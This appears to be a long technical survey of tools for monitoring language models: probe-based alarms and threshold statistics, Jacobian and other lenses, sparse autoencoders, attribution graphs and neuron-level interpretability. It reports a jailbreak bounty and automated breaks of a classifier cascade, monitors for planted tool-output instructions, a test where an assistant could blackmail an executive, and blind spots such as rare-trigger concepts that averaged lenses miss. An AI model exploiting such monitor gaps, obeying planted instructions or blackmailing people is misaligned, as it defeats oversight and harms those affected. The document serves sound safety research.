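The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Over more than 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts, participants found one serious jailbreak and none that worked on all eight with enough detail. The cascade without a probe would have had about two serious jailbreaks in the same number of attempts, based on its earlier rate, so the difference could easily be chance. Bounty participants had also failed to find a jailbreak that worked on every question against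 that cascade, but experts outside the programme later broke it with automated tools and considerable effort.

A threshold that suits one group of users may not suit another. In their laboratory comparisons, the researchers set every monitor to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with an AI model. At that setting, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. A chemist would therefore see a false alarm rate higher than 0.1%.

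### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

An operator may want to promise that at most 5% of harmless cases will trigger an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examines what it takes to support such a promise and how often it holds on new cases.

The simplest method is to collect some harmless examples and use their highest score as the threshold. The promise fails if more than 5% of all harmless cases score above it. That can happen only if every example came from the lower-scoring 95%. With *m* examples, the chance of this is at most 0.95 multiplied by itself *m* times. It falls below 5% at 59 examples, so 59 is the fewest that can support a 5% limit with 95% confidence. In general, for a limit *α* and an accepted chance of failure *δ*, the requirement is:

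*m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)*

A 10% limit requires 29 examples, and a 1% limit requires 299. A limit of 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's system flagged, would require almost 6,000. The examples must be independent, so ten runs of the same task count as one. With more than the minimum, an operator can lower the threshold and catch more. For instance, with 100 examples and a 10% limit, the threshold can be set at the fifth-highest score.

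Gao tested this method on four tasks. One used the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues. In another, the monitor had to predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. The other two involved agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. The monitor had to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output in one, and whether an agent would fail a task in a web application in the other. The table gives the results for monitors that used only activations.

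| Task | AUROC | Harmless examples | False alarms, 5% limit | Caught, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 0.94 | 69 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
| Refusals | 0.93 | 372 | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
| Planted instructions | 0.80 | 100 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| Web tasks | 0.87 | 23 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

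For web tasks, 23 examples were too few to support even a 10% limit on false alarms, so the method set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao rightly does not count this as a false alarm rate of zero. For high-stakes conversations, 69 examples were enough, but only with a very cautious threshold. This kept the false alarm rate far below the limit, but the monitor caught only half of the cases that mattered.

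The planted-instructions monitor exceeded its 10% limit on false alarms, flagging 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%. A monitor that read the text and one that combined text with activations both flagged 20%. If the test cases had been like those used to set the threshold, the chance of a result as bad as 14 in 75 would have been less than 0.2%. The likely cause is that the test used different tasks. On the refusal task, the text monitor also exceeded its 10% limit, flagging 11.8% of harmless cases.

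The size of the failure on planted instructions also depends on how Gao counted false alarms. The agent attempted each task up to ten times, and one alarm on any harmless attempt made the whole case a false alarm. Gao later repeated the analysis with one attempt per case and new thresholds. There were only 34 harmless cases, of which the text monitor flagged three (8.8%) and the combined monitor flagged four (11.8%).

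Each check by any monitor on an agent is another chance for a false alarm. If each check has a 5% false positive rate and the errors are independent, a harmless task has a 40% chance of triggering at least one alarm with ten checks, and a 64% chance with 20. An operator who wants to limit interruptions per task therefore has to set the threshold using whole tasks rather than single steps.

An average false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate in one part of the traffic. At the 5% limit, the text monitor for planted instructions flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall, but both false alarms were in tasks involving Slack, where the rate was 14%.

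The monitor with the best AUROC is not necessarily the best alarm. On the refusal task, Gao trained a version to perform well at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. This was an exploratory test on data Gao had already examined, and a similar attempt at the 5% limit made detection much worse.

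Collecting the activations was not the obstacle in any of these tests. On Qwen2.5-7B, the model behind both agent tasks, saving one layer's activations caused no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time and slowed it by 0.067% when it handled eight at once. The saved activations took 4 to 41 mebibytes of memory, depending on the length of the text. These figures exclude the probe's own time and memory use, and the time people would spend reviewing its alarms.

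## Lenses that show internal activity as words

A lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary, so a researcher may find something they had not thought to look for. A probe, by contrast, detects one property, which its engineers have to choose in advance and illustrate with labelled examples.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, the earliest of these methods, applies the model's unembedding matrix to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This matrix normally turns the final vector into token scores, or logits. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) credit a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, with introducing the method in 2020.

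The logit lens works well near the end of the model. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a late activation already resembles the final vector. In earlier layers, the direction for a concept may differ from its direction at the end, in which case the unembedding matrix gives nonsense. Anthropic's researchers tried the logit lens on a prompt where the model had to infer the unstated word "Mars" to reach "red". Both words appeared in the later layers, but before about 58% of the way through the model, the lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

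The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects each layer's activation with a matrix and a fixed offset, fitted to predict the model's actual output as closely as possible. This makes the early layers readable, but often by showing a prediction of the final answer. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model, in place of the intermediate step that led to it.

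The researchers found that, in roughly the first third of the model, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage came from the offset, which is the same for every activation. At those depths, the lens predicted plausible words that depended little on the activation it was supposed to describe.

### How the Jacobian lens works

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a model's later layers respond to a small change in an earlier one, instead of fitting a correction to the model's answers. The measurement is a Jacobian, a table of how each number in one list affects each number in another.

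Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation. In one prompt, raising the first number in a middle layer by 0.01 raises the two numbers of the final vector by 0.02 and 0.03. In another prompt, the same change lowers the first final number by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.01. Averaged over the two prompts, the first final number stays the same and the second rises by 0.02, twice the size of the original change. Suppose also that raising the second middle-layer number by 0.01 always raises the first final number by 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged. The averaged Jacobian, *J*, then has the rows (0, 1) and (2, 0).

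Multiplying the activation *h* = (4, 1) by *J* gives (0 × 4 + 1 × 1, 2 × 4 + 0 × 1) = (1, 8). If the first number in the result is the score for "is" and the second is the score for "spider", the J-lens ranks "spider" first. The logit lens would use (4, 1) directly as the scores and rank "is" first.

For a real model, the researchers run 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, taken from text similar to the model's training data. For each position and layer, they calculate how a small change would affect the final vector at that position and at every later one in the prompt. They average the results over all positions and prompts to get one matrix *J* per layer. From then on, they can read any activation *h* from that layer with one formula:

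*lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))*

Here *norm* is the model's usual rescaling before its final step, *W_U* is the unembedding matrix, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. Sorting these probabilities gives the ranked list of words. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured effects on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, which sometimes added noise.

A high-ranked word is one that the activation tends to make more likely, now or later, across many contexts, so the model may not be about to write it. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) wrote *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* at Anthropic's invitation. One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, points out that the later positions matter a great deal. Versions of the J-lens restricted to the current token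 scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

Nanda also explains why a Jacobian might reveal more than a fitted correction. If activations about basketball usually lead the model to further associations, a fitted correction will include those associations. A Jacobian measures the effects of a change too small to set off that processing, so it mostly reflects what the activation already contains.

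The researchers compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known unstated step. The J-lens was best at finding the step on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens found almost nothing on two of the sets. But at predicting the model's next token, the tuned lens was best and the J-lens was worst through most of the model. The team that built the J-lens chose the six sets of prompts to contain the kind of step that the J-lens is meant to find.

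### What a researcher sees

The researchers' software displays the readings as a grid, with a cell for each token position at each layer. Each cell shows its top-ranked word. A user can select a position to see the full ranked word lists at every layer, or select a layer to see them at every position. They can also pin a word to see a heat map of its rank across the grid.

The team used 25 evenly spaced layers, numbered from 0 to 100 by percentage of the model's depth. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, most lists are noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, many contain recognisable concepts related to the task. In the last few layers, the lists switch to the next token. When the researchers asked the model to count to five, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the middle layers, although neither was in the prompt or the answer.

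The grid can also show the order of the steps in a calculation. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. At the last token of the prompt, 21 reached the top rank at around layer 71, 42 reached it about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, reached it only in the final layers.

For a text of 1,000 tokens, a lens applied at 25 layers produces 25,000 lists of words, one for each token at each layer. Someone who searches them for a suspicious word has many chances to find one by accident, just as a probe that checks repeatedly has more chances to raise a false alarm.

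### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

The J-lens found the unstated word "spider" in the model's internal activity as it processed the prompt about the legs of the animal that spins webs. This suggests that the model identified the animal first, but it might have found the number of legs another way, with "spider" as a by-product. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this second possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

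The researchers tested this by changing the activations. The J-lens gives each token a direction, computed by multiplying *J* by the token's row of the unembedding matrix. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), this is exactly the direction in which a small push raises the token's score most, averaged over contexts.

The researchers swap two words by exchanging how much of each word's direction the activation contains. Suppose a toy activation is (3, 0.5, 7), the "spider" direction is (1, 0, 0) and the "ant" direction is (0, 1, 0). After the swap, the activation is (0.5, 3, 7). Real directions overlap, so the program first finds the pair of amounts that best fits the activation when the two directions are combined. If *V* is the matrix with the two directions as columns, *c* is the pair of amounts and *c′* is the same pair reversed, the swap changes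 the activation *h* to *h + V(c′ − c)*.

The researchers made this change at every token position, which changed the answer from "8" to "6". If "spider" had been only a by-product, the answer should have stayed the same. A swap is stronger evidence than a reading because it tests whether the answer depends on the concept.

Another possible explanation is that the direction for "spider" contains a little of "8", and the one for "ant" a little of "6", so that the swap changes the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves, starting at different depths. If the animal swap worked through a hidden answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Over many prompts, swapping the unstated step took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer.

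Nanda finds this persuasive overall. But when he repeated the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, swapping the step and swapping the answer worked about equally well on some of the prompts he examined, so the alternative explanation may apply to some cases.

Anthropic's researchers also tested whether the J-lens directions matter more than others. For 90 prompts, they found a direction for the unstated step without the lens, by averaging activations from other prompts that implied the same thing. They then split this direction into a part built from 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers swapped the remainder while holding the J-lens content for the original step at its pre-swap values,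 the figure fell to 6%.

A single swap can affect several kinds of answer. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first, rising to 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the readings before the swap, especially number words. The model may represent those concepts in directions that do not match any single token, so a failed swap is weak evidence that the model did not use the concept.

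### What the lens misses

The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that the lens can express. It consists of all the activations they can build by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens directions, usually 25 or fewer. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The rest includes much of the model's work on grammar and formatting. It also includes information that the model can use without the J-space, as in the experiment where it continued a Spanish passage after the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French".

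Dehaene and colleagues note that many of the 25 directions may describe aspects of the same thing. When the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, the readings at any point included only about six of the words it had read so far, and only one or two at a single layer. But when the words were all animals, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including animals the model had not yet reached. A reading can therefore include a word that is only related to the text, such as "whale" when the text has mentioned only a shark.

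The basic J-lens is also limited to single tokens. In a test where an AI assistant had the chance to blackmail an executive, the J-lens showed only "black" and "ext", presumably the beginnings of "blackmail" and "extortion". To find longer words, the researchers built a template lens with a vocabulary of about 12,700 words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that led up to it, then averaged the model's activations just before the word would appear. This lens found "blackmail", but it sometimes skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Building it also takes a few hundred runs of the model per word. An oracle lens produces short phrases such as "personal leverage over him" but requires training two more models.

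Even a complete list of words would leave out how they relate. A reading that contains "user", "assistant" and "threat" does not show who is threatening whom.

A word can also appear just because someone mentioned it. In one experiment, researchers named a concept in the prompt, then had the model copy an unrelated sentence. On most trials, the concept ranked first in at least one cell while the model was copying. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference, but calling it irrelevant made it appear less. An alarm triggered by particular words in the readings could therefore flag many conversations that only mention a dangerous subject.

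It is unclear whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether they contain something the lens can't read. One experiment that didn't use the lens suggests that something changes about a third of the way through the layers. The researchers replaced the starting vector for a country's name with a blend of the vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the activation stayed between the two in proportion to the blend. From around layer 38, where the lens's readings start to make sense, it was usually close to one country or the other. This supports the idea that something changes near that layer, but the earlier layers could still contain content that the lens misses.

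Some lists in the middle layers make no sense either. The researchers say they have not measured how often this happens and do not know whether the cause is noise, concepts without a single-token name, or meaningful content they failed to recognise.

### What averaging keeps and removes

A Jacobian describes only the effect of a very small change. Larger changes can have disproportionate effects, and effects also vary with context. Ostrow and colleagues compared individual Jacobians with their average in four open models and found that the two can look quite different. They therefore asked which kinds of direction are preserved in the average.

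Their answer is a product of three quantities. The first, *a*, is the average size of a direction's effect on the final layer, at the later tokens it reaches. The others, *ρ_τ* and *ρ_c*, range from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent that effect is from one later token to another and from one context to another. The averaged Jacobian gives a direction the strength:

*a × ρ_τ × ρ_c*

A direction with an effect of 10 but a context consistency of 0.1 has a strength of at most 1. The lens gives more weight to a direction with an effect of 2 and perfect consistency, because its strength is 2. None of these quantities depends on how much of the model's activity lies along the direction, which helps explain how the J-space can matter even though it is such a small share of that activity.

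The formula also predicts what the lens will tend to show and miss. A document's topic should show up well because it affects many later words in a similar way. Grammatical information changes from word to word, so much of it should cancel out. A concept should also cancel out if its effect depends on the context, such as whether the user has said that today is opposite day. This could matter for safety, since a concept that affects the model's output only after a rare trigger would presumably contribute little to an average over ordinary text.

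Ostrow and colleagues tested the formula on small two-layer models that learned to predict sequences generated by hidden states. They varied each of the three quantities in turn, and the lens ranked the hidden states in the predicted order in almost every run. They acknowledge that they studied only toy models, so it is still unknown whether the formula also predicts the lens's blind spots in a model like Claude.

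*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) instead argues that the averaged Jacobian approximates the best linear prediction of the model's present and future outputs. The two would match exactly if activations followed a bell curve and certain other conditions held. Ostrow and colleagues object to this kind of argument because real activations include extreme values that a bell curve would almost never produce. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* does analyse the errors that arise when the bell-curve assumption fails, so the disagreement is partly about how large those errors are.

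### Tests on other models

Anthropic released its code and a public demonstration on open models, so others can check the method. In the most direct check so far, Nanda reports that his team reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, so these findings are unlikely to be specific to Claude. He is less sure about the finer claims about the J-space, and thinks some of them may have other explanations or may not hold in other models.

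Other researchers have begun to use the lens. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies it to models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to find words for directions found by other methods. This second use assumes the lens is accurate, so it adds little evidence that the readings are correct.

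### Cost per token and live use

Preparing the lens takes far more computation than using it, but the developer has to do it only once per model. For each prompt, the program runs one backward pass for every number in the final vector, tracing effects back through the model. For gpt-oss-120b, with 2,880 numbers per activation, 1,000 prompts would require about 2.9 million backward passes. On Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens outperformed the other two lenses with as few as ten prompts, which would require 28,800 passes on gpt-oss-120b.

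Anthropic's researchers describe each reading as a single matrix multiplication per layer. On gpt-oss-120b, that would take about 17 million arithmetic operations per token, and ranking the whole vocabulary of 201,088 tokens would add about 1.2 billion. The total for one layer is about one-fourteenth of what McKenzie and colleagues estimated for a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters. Reading all 36 layers would take about 42 billion operations, more than twice that estimate.

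For live monitoring, an operator could choose 50 words in advance and compute only their scores, rather than ranking every word. Each score takes about as much computation as a simple probe, and all 50 would take roughly 290,000 operations per token at one layer. The operator would still need labelled examples to choose a threshold and measure its false alarm rate, but not to find the directions.

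*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests using the lens to flag transcripts for review on a large scale. Live use is still only a proposal, since none of the experiments described here ran the lens on live traffic or measured the false positive rate of such a word list. Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives. He would use it at the start of an offline investigation to suggest explanations that researchers can test by other means. Anthropic's researchers have used it offline in safety tests and on models that colleagues had trained to misbehave.

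## Feature dictionaries and attribution graphs

The Jacobian lens can only identify concepts that have a word in the model's vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own dictionary of concepts, called features, from the model's activations, and researchers label them afterwards. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others as the model produced one token of output.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

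A model's neurons look like natural entries for a dictionary. Each MLP contains thousands of them. A neuron reads the residual stream, computes a single number, and adds that number times a fixed vector back to the stream. If every neuron stood for one concept, researchers could identify the concepts a model is using by listing its active neurons.

Many neurons instead respond to several things that seem unrelated, which researchers call polysemanticity. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two terms as synonyms, since superposition is a theory of what causes the polysemanticity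 that researchers observe.

Suppose two neurons represent three concepts, with the directions (1, 0) for "dog", (−0.5, 0.87) for "rain" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "tax". A text about dogs produces the activation (1, 0), which scores 1 for "dog" and −0.5 for each of the others. Later layers can identify the concept correctly if they ignore negative scores. But the first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, so no single label fits that neuron.

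A text about dogs in the rain produces (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts now score only about 0.5. Packing concepts together this way therefore works well only when they rarely occur together. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* makes the same point about three dimensions, where a network can store more than three features without much loss if each is rarely active.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

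An SAE tries to recover directions like those for "dog", "rain" and "tax" from a large collection of activations, without any labels. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of feature strengths *f*. Its decoder then uses those strengths to build an approximation, *x̂*, of the original activation:

*f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)*

*x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of *W_dec* is the direction of one feature. The list *f* usually has many more entries than the activation, but almost all of them are zero for any given token. Training produces this result by minimising a loss with two terms:

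*loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i*

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which in this simple version is a chosen number, *λ*, times the sum of the feature strengths.

With *λ* set to 0.1, an SAE could rebuild the activation (2, 0.1) exactly from "dog" at a strength of 2.06 and "rain" at 0.11, for a penalty of 0.217. Using "dog" alone at a strength of 2 would produce (2, 0). That adds a squared error of 0.01 but lowers the penalty to 0.2, for a total loss of 0.210. Using "dog" alone therefore has the lower loss, although it omits the trace of "rain". Raising *λ* gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

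To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model looks for what the passages have in common. The label is a guess based on those examples.

SAEs build on decades of work on sparse coding, and by mid-2024 researchers were using them on models with billions of parameters, according to Barez and colleagues. The survey also lists recurring faults: some features never activate, some duplicate others, and some concepts are split across several features. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting values can learn different dictionaries. Readable labels don't prove that an SAE has found something the model learned, since SAEs can find readable features even in networks with random weights.

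### Building an attribution graph

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the model. To explain an answer, researchers also need to know how features in one layer produce features in later ones. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* explains that this is hard with SAEs because a typical feature combines many neurons, each of which responds nonlinearly to its input. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a small number of active features in between.

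Anthropic's attribution graphs use a variant called a cross-layer transcoder, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features.

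Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs produces a replacement model that approximates the original. On an 18-layer test model, the replacement's top choice for the next token matched the original's only 50% of the time. This test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, a diagram of the replacement model alone could easily misrepresent the original.

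The researchers therefore correct the replacement for each prompt they study. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output, and they hold attention fixed at the original model's pattern. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. The added differences appear in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.

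With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another becomes a multiplication:

*link strength = activation of the source feature × weight between the two features*

If one feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a target, the link has a strength of 1.5. A second feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.25 contributes −0.5. The target receives a total of 1 and becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

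Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A pruning program keeps the features and links with the most influence on the output. At its default settings, it removes about nine in ten nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links usually remain. A researcher then groups features with similar meanings by hand to make a diagram small enough to read.

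Because attribution graphs hold attention fixed, they also don't explain why a model attends to particular words. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it correctly wrote "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mattered by affecting which words the model attended to.

### Tracing the capital of Texas

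Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one example, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

The graph contained a path for each explanation. In one, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for saying the name of a capital to activate features for saying "Austin". The other path went directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

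The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

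They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. When they substituted these for the Texas features in the Dallas prompt, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Like the swap of "spider" for "ant", this is good evidence that the model used the unstated step. When the replacement for Texas wasn't a US state, the new features sometimes had to be applied more strongly, perhaps because they fitted less naturally into this computation.

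Some of these checks are weaker than they look. The procedure holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer have to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement can be trivial, and they give the most weight to changes in the model's answer.

Feature labels can also be misleading. One of the Texas features was active mainly in text about law and government in Texas, which had little to do with its role here. Someone who saw that label in a list might conclude the model was thinking about legislation.

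### A quarter of prompts, and an hour or two each

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model was doing. A trained analyst could often spot a key mechanism in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, but testing that understanding could take longer.

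These times rule out live monitoring by hand. Each graph explains one token, so at an hour per graph, an analyst would need 500 hours to trace every token of a 500-token answer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that makes the method easier to use offline by generating graphs for popular open models.

The larger problem for a safety audit is that the graphs can miss important computations. Lindsey and colleagues consider this very likely, and say that finding nothing wrong should only slightly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous. A graph that does reveal a worrying step is more useful, because researchers can test that step directly.

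### Are SAE features better than probes?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that detectors built on SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in kinds of user prompts absent from the training data. If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, detectors built from them should work well on new kinds of text. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority but did not abandon SAEs. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models' internals, now hosts the team's Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for Google's open Gemma 3 models.

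Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested the idea more broadly in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using conditions in which a ready-made dictionary should help most, such as when labelled examples are scarce or some labels are wrong. SAE-based probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not reliably improve the results.

A likely reason is that the SAE learns its dictionary before anyone has decided what to detect. It also discards part of each activation, like the trace of "rain" in the toy example, and the discarded part may distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. A probe can use the whole activation. Both tests started with a known property and labelled examples, as a live alarm does. SAEs are more useful to researchers who don't yet know what to look for, and auditors have used them in contests to find a model's hidden objective.

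### The return to neurons

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Ameisen and colleagues had already noted that their graphs could use neurons in place of trained features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. They used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons, which avoids training a replacement for the MLPs and the reconstruction errors a replacement introduces.

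Someone reading such a circuit still needs to know what each neuron does. Transluce, the nonprofit laboratory that did the work on neuron circuits, had developed software for this in 2024. The software uses one language model to generate descriptions of a neuron from passages that activate it, and another to test how well each description predicts the neuron's activity.

The argument became public in October 2026, when Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* rejected superposition as the explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish that explanation. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Another neuron, in a language model, seemed to respond to "pr", encoded web addresses and Bengali text, but when he decoded the addresses and translated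 the Bengali, he found more words with "pr".

He argues that neurons usually develop by extending to related patterns. One that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he counts each side as a "pole". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

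Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, an older model. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons had one main meaning. The increase from 1.7% to 70% is still large, though the tools and the test had also changed. Cammarata says the percentage depends on how many weak activations an auditor counts and on what qualifies as one meaning.

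Neel Nanda thinks the essay makes that last judgement too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he thinks several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic and that the work does little to change the overall picture. He also doubts that readable parts would give a complete account, since a harmless-looking neuron could contribute to a dangerous plan in combination with others. This objection is more serious for monitoring because it would hold even if every neuron had a clear label.

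A later Goodfire paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer open model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations on each run increased its prediction loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions seem to depend mostly on a small number of strong activations. Most neurons had one function or one that far outweighed the rest, though the researchers agree that some are genuinely polysemantic.

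AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the task was easy because the alternatives were random text. If a neuron fires on very few ordinary passages, most of the judge's positive predictions could still be wrong. A stricter test replaced each neuron's strong activations with values a model predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

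Descriptions can also miss what a neuron contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on when the neuron fires did not mention "John". When Shone and Dunlap looked at outputs instead, they found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, so a single neuron is seldom the full explanation.

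Neurons used as alarms have the same weakness as SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons to detect harmful text without using any labelled examples. These neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could be a reasonable stopgap for an operator who has no labelled examples yet.

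OpenAI has tried to make the model itself simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers trained small models in which most of the weights connecting units are zero. At the same level of performance, the circuits for individual tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model. The approach requires training a new model, though preliminary results suggest researchers could adapt it to explain existing ones.

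### Reading a live list of features

Some tools show which features or neurons are active on text a user enters. Transluce released one called Monitor in 2024. It ran Llama-3.1-8B, grouped the active neurons by their descriptions, and let the user strengthen or suppress a group. In Transluce's demonstration, the model wrongly said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The active neurons included some for the September 11 attacks and others for Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. After the researchers suppressed neurons of these kinds, the model answered correctly.

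Neuronpedia covers more models and methods, including SAE features, probes, attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Both tools are research displays for open models, and neither was built to stop a harmful answer from reaching a customer.

Running a full dictionary on every token would take a lot of compute. For gpt-oss-120b, an SAE with a million features would need about 5.8 billion operations per token at one layer. An operator who wanted only one feature could compute it alone with about 5,800 operations, the same as a simple probe. Anthropic already uses selected features in this way to monitor transcripts.

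When a feature appears in such a list, a viewer can conclude that the activation contains a pattern also found in the passages behind the feature's label. The activity of the September 11 neurons alone would not have shown why the model got the comparison wrong. They were linked to the mistake because the answer changed when they were suppressed along with the Bible neurons.

The absence of a feature is harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" were active before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet, which ended with that word. They found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have had no features for the planned word.

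The volume of output is another problem, since even a short transcript can produce thousands or even millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or word choice. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an SAE that takes as input the average activation over a whole conversation turn. The researchers trained this SAE and an ordinary one on activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, then tried both on an exchange in which a user asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's top feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

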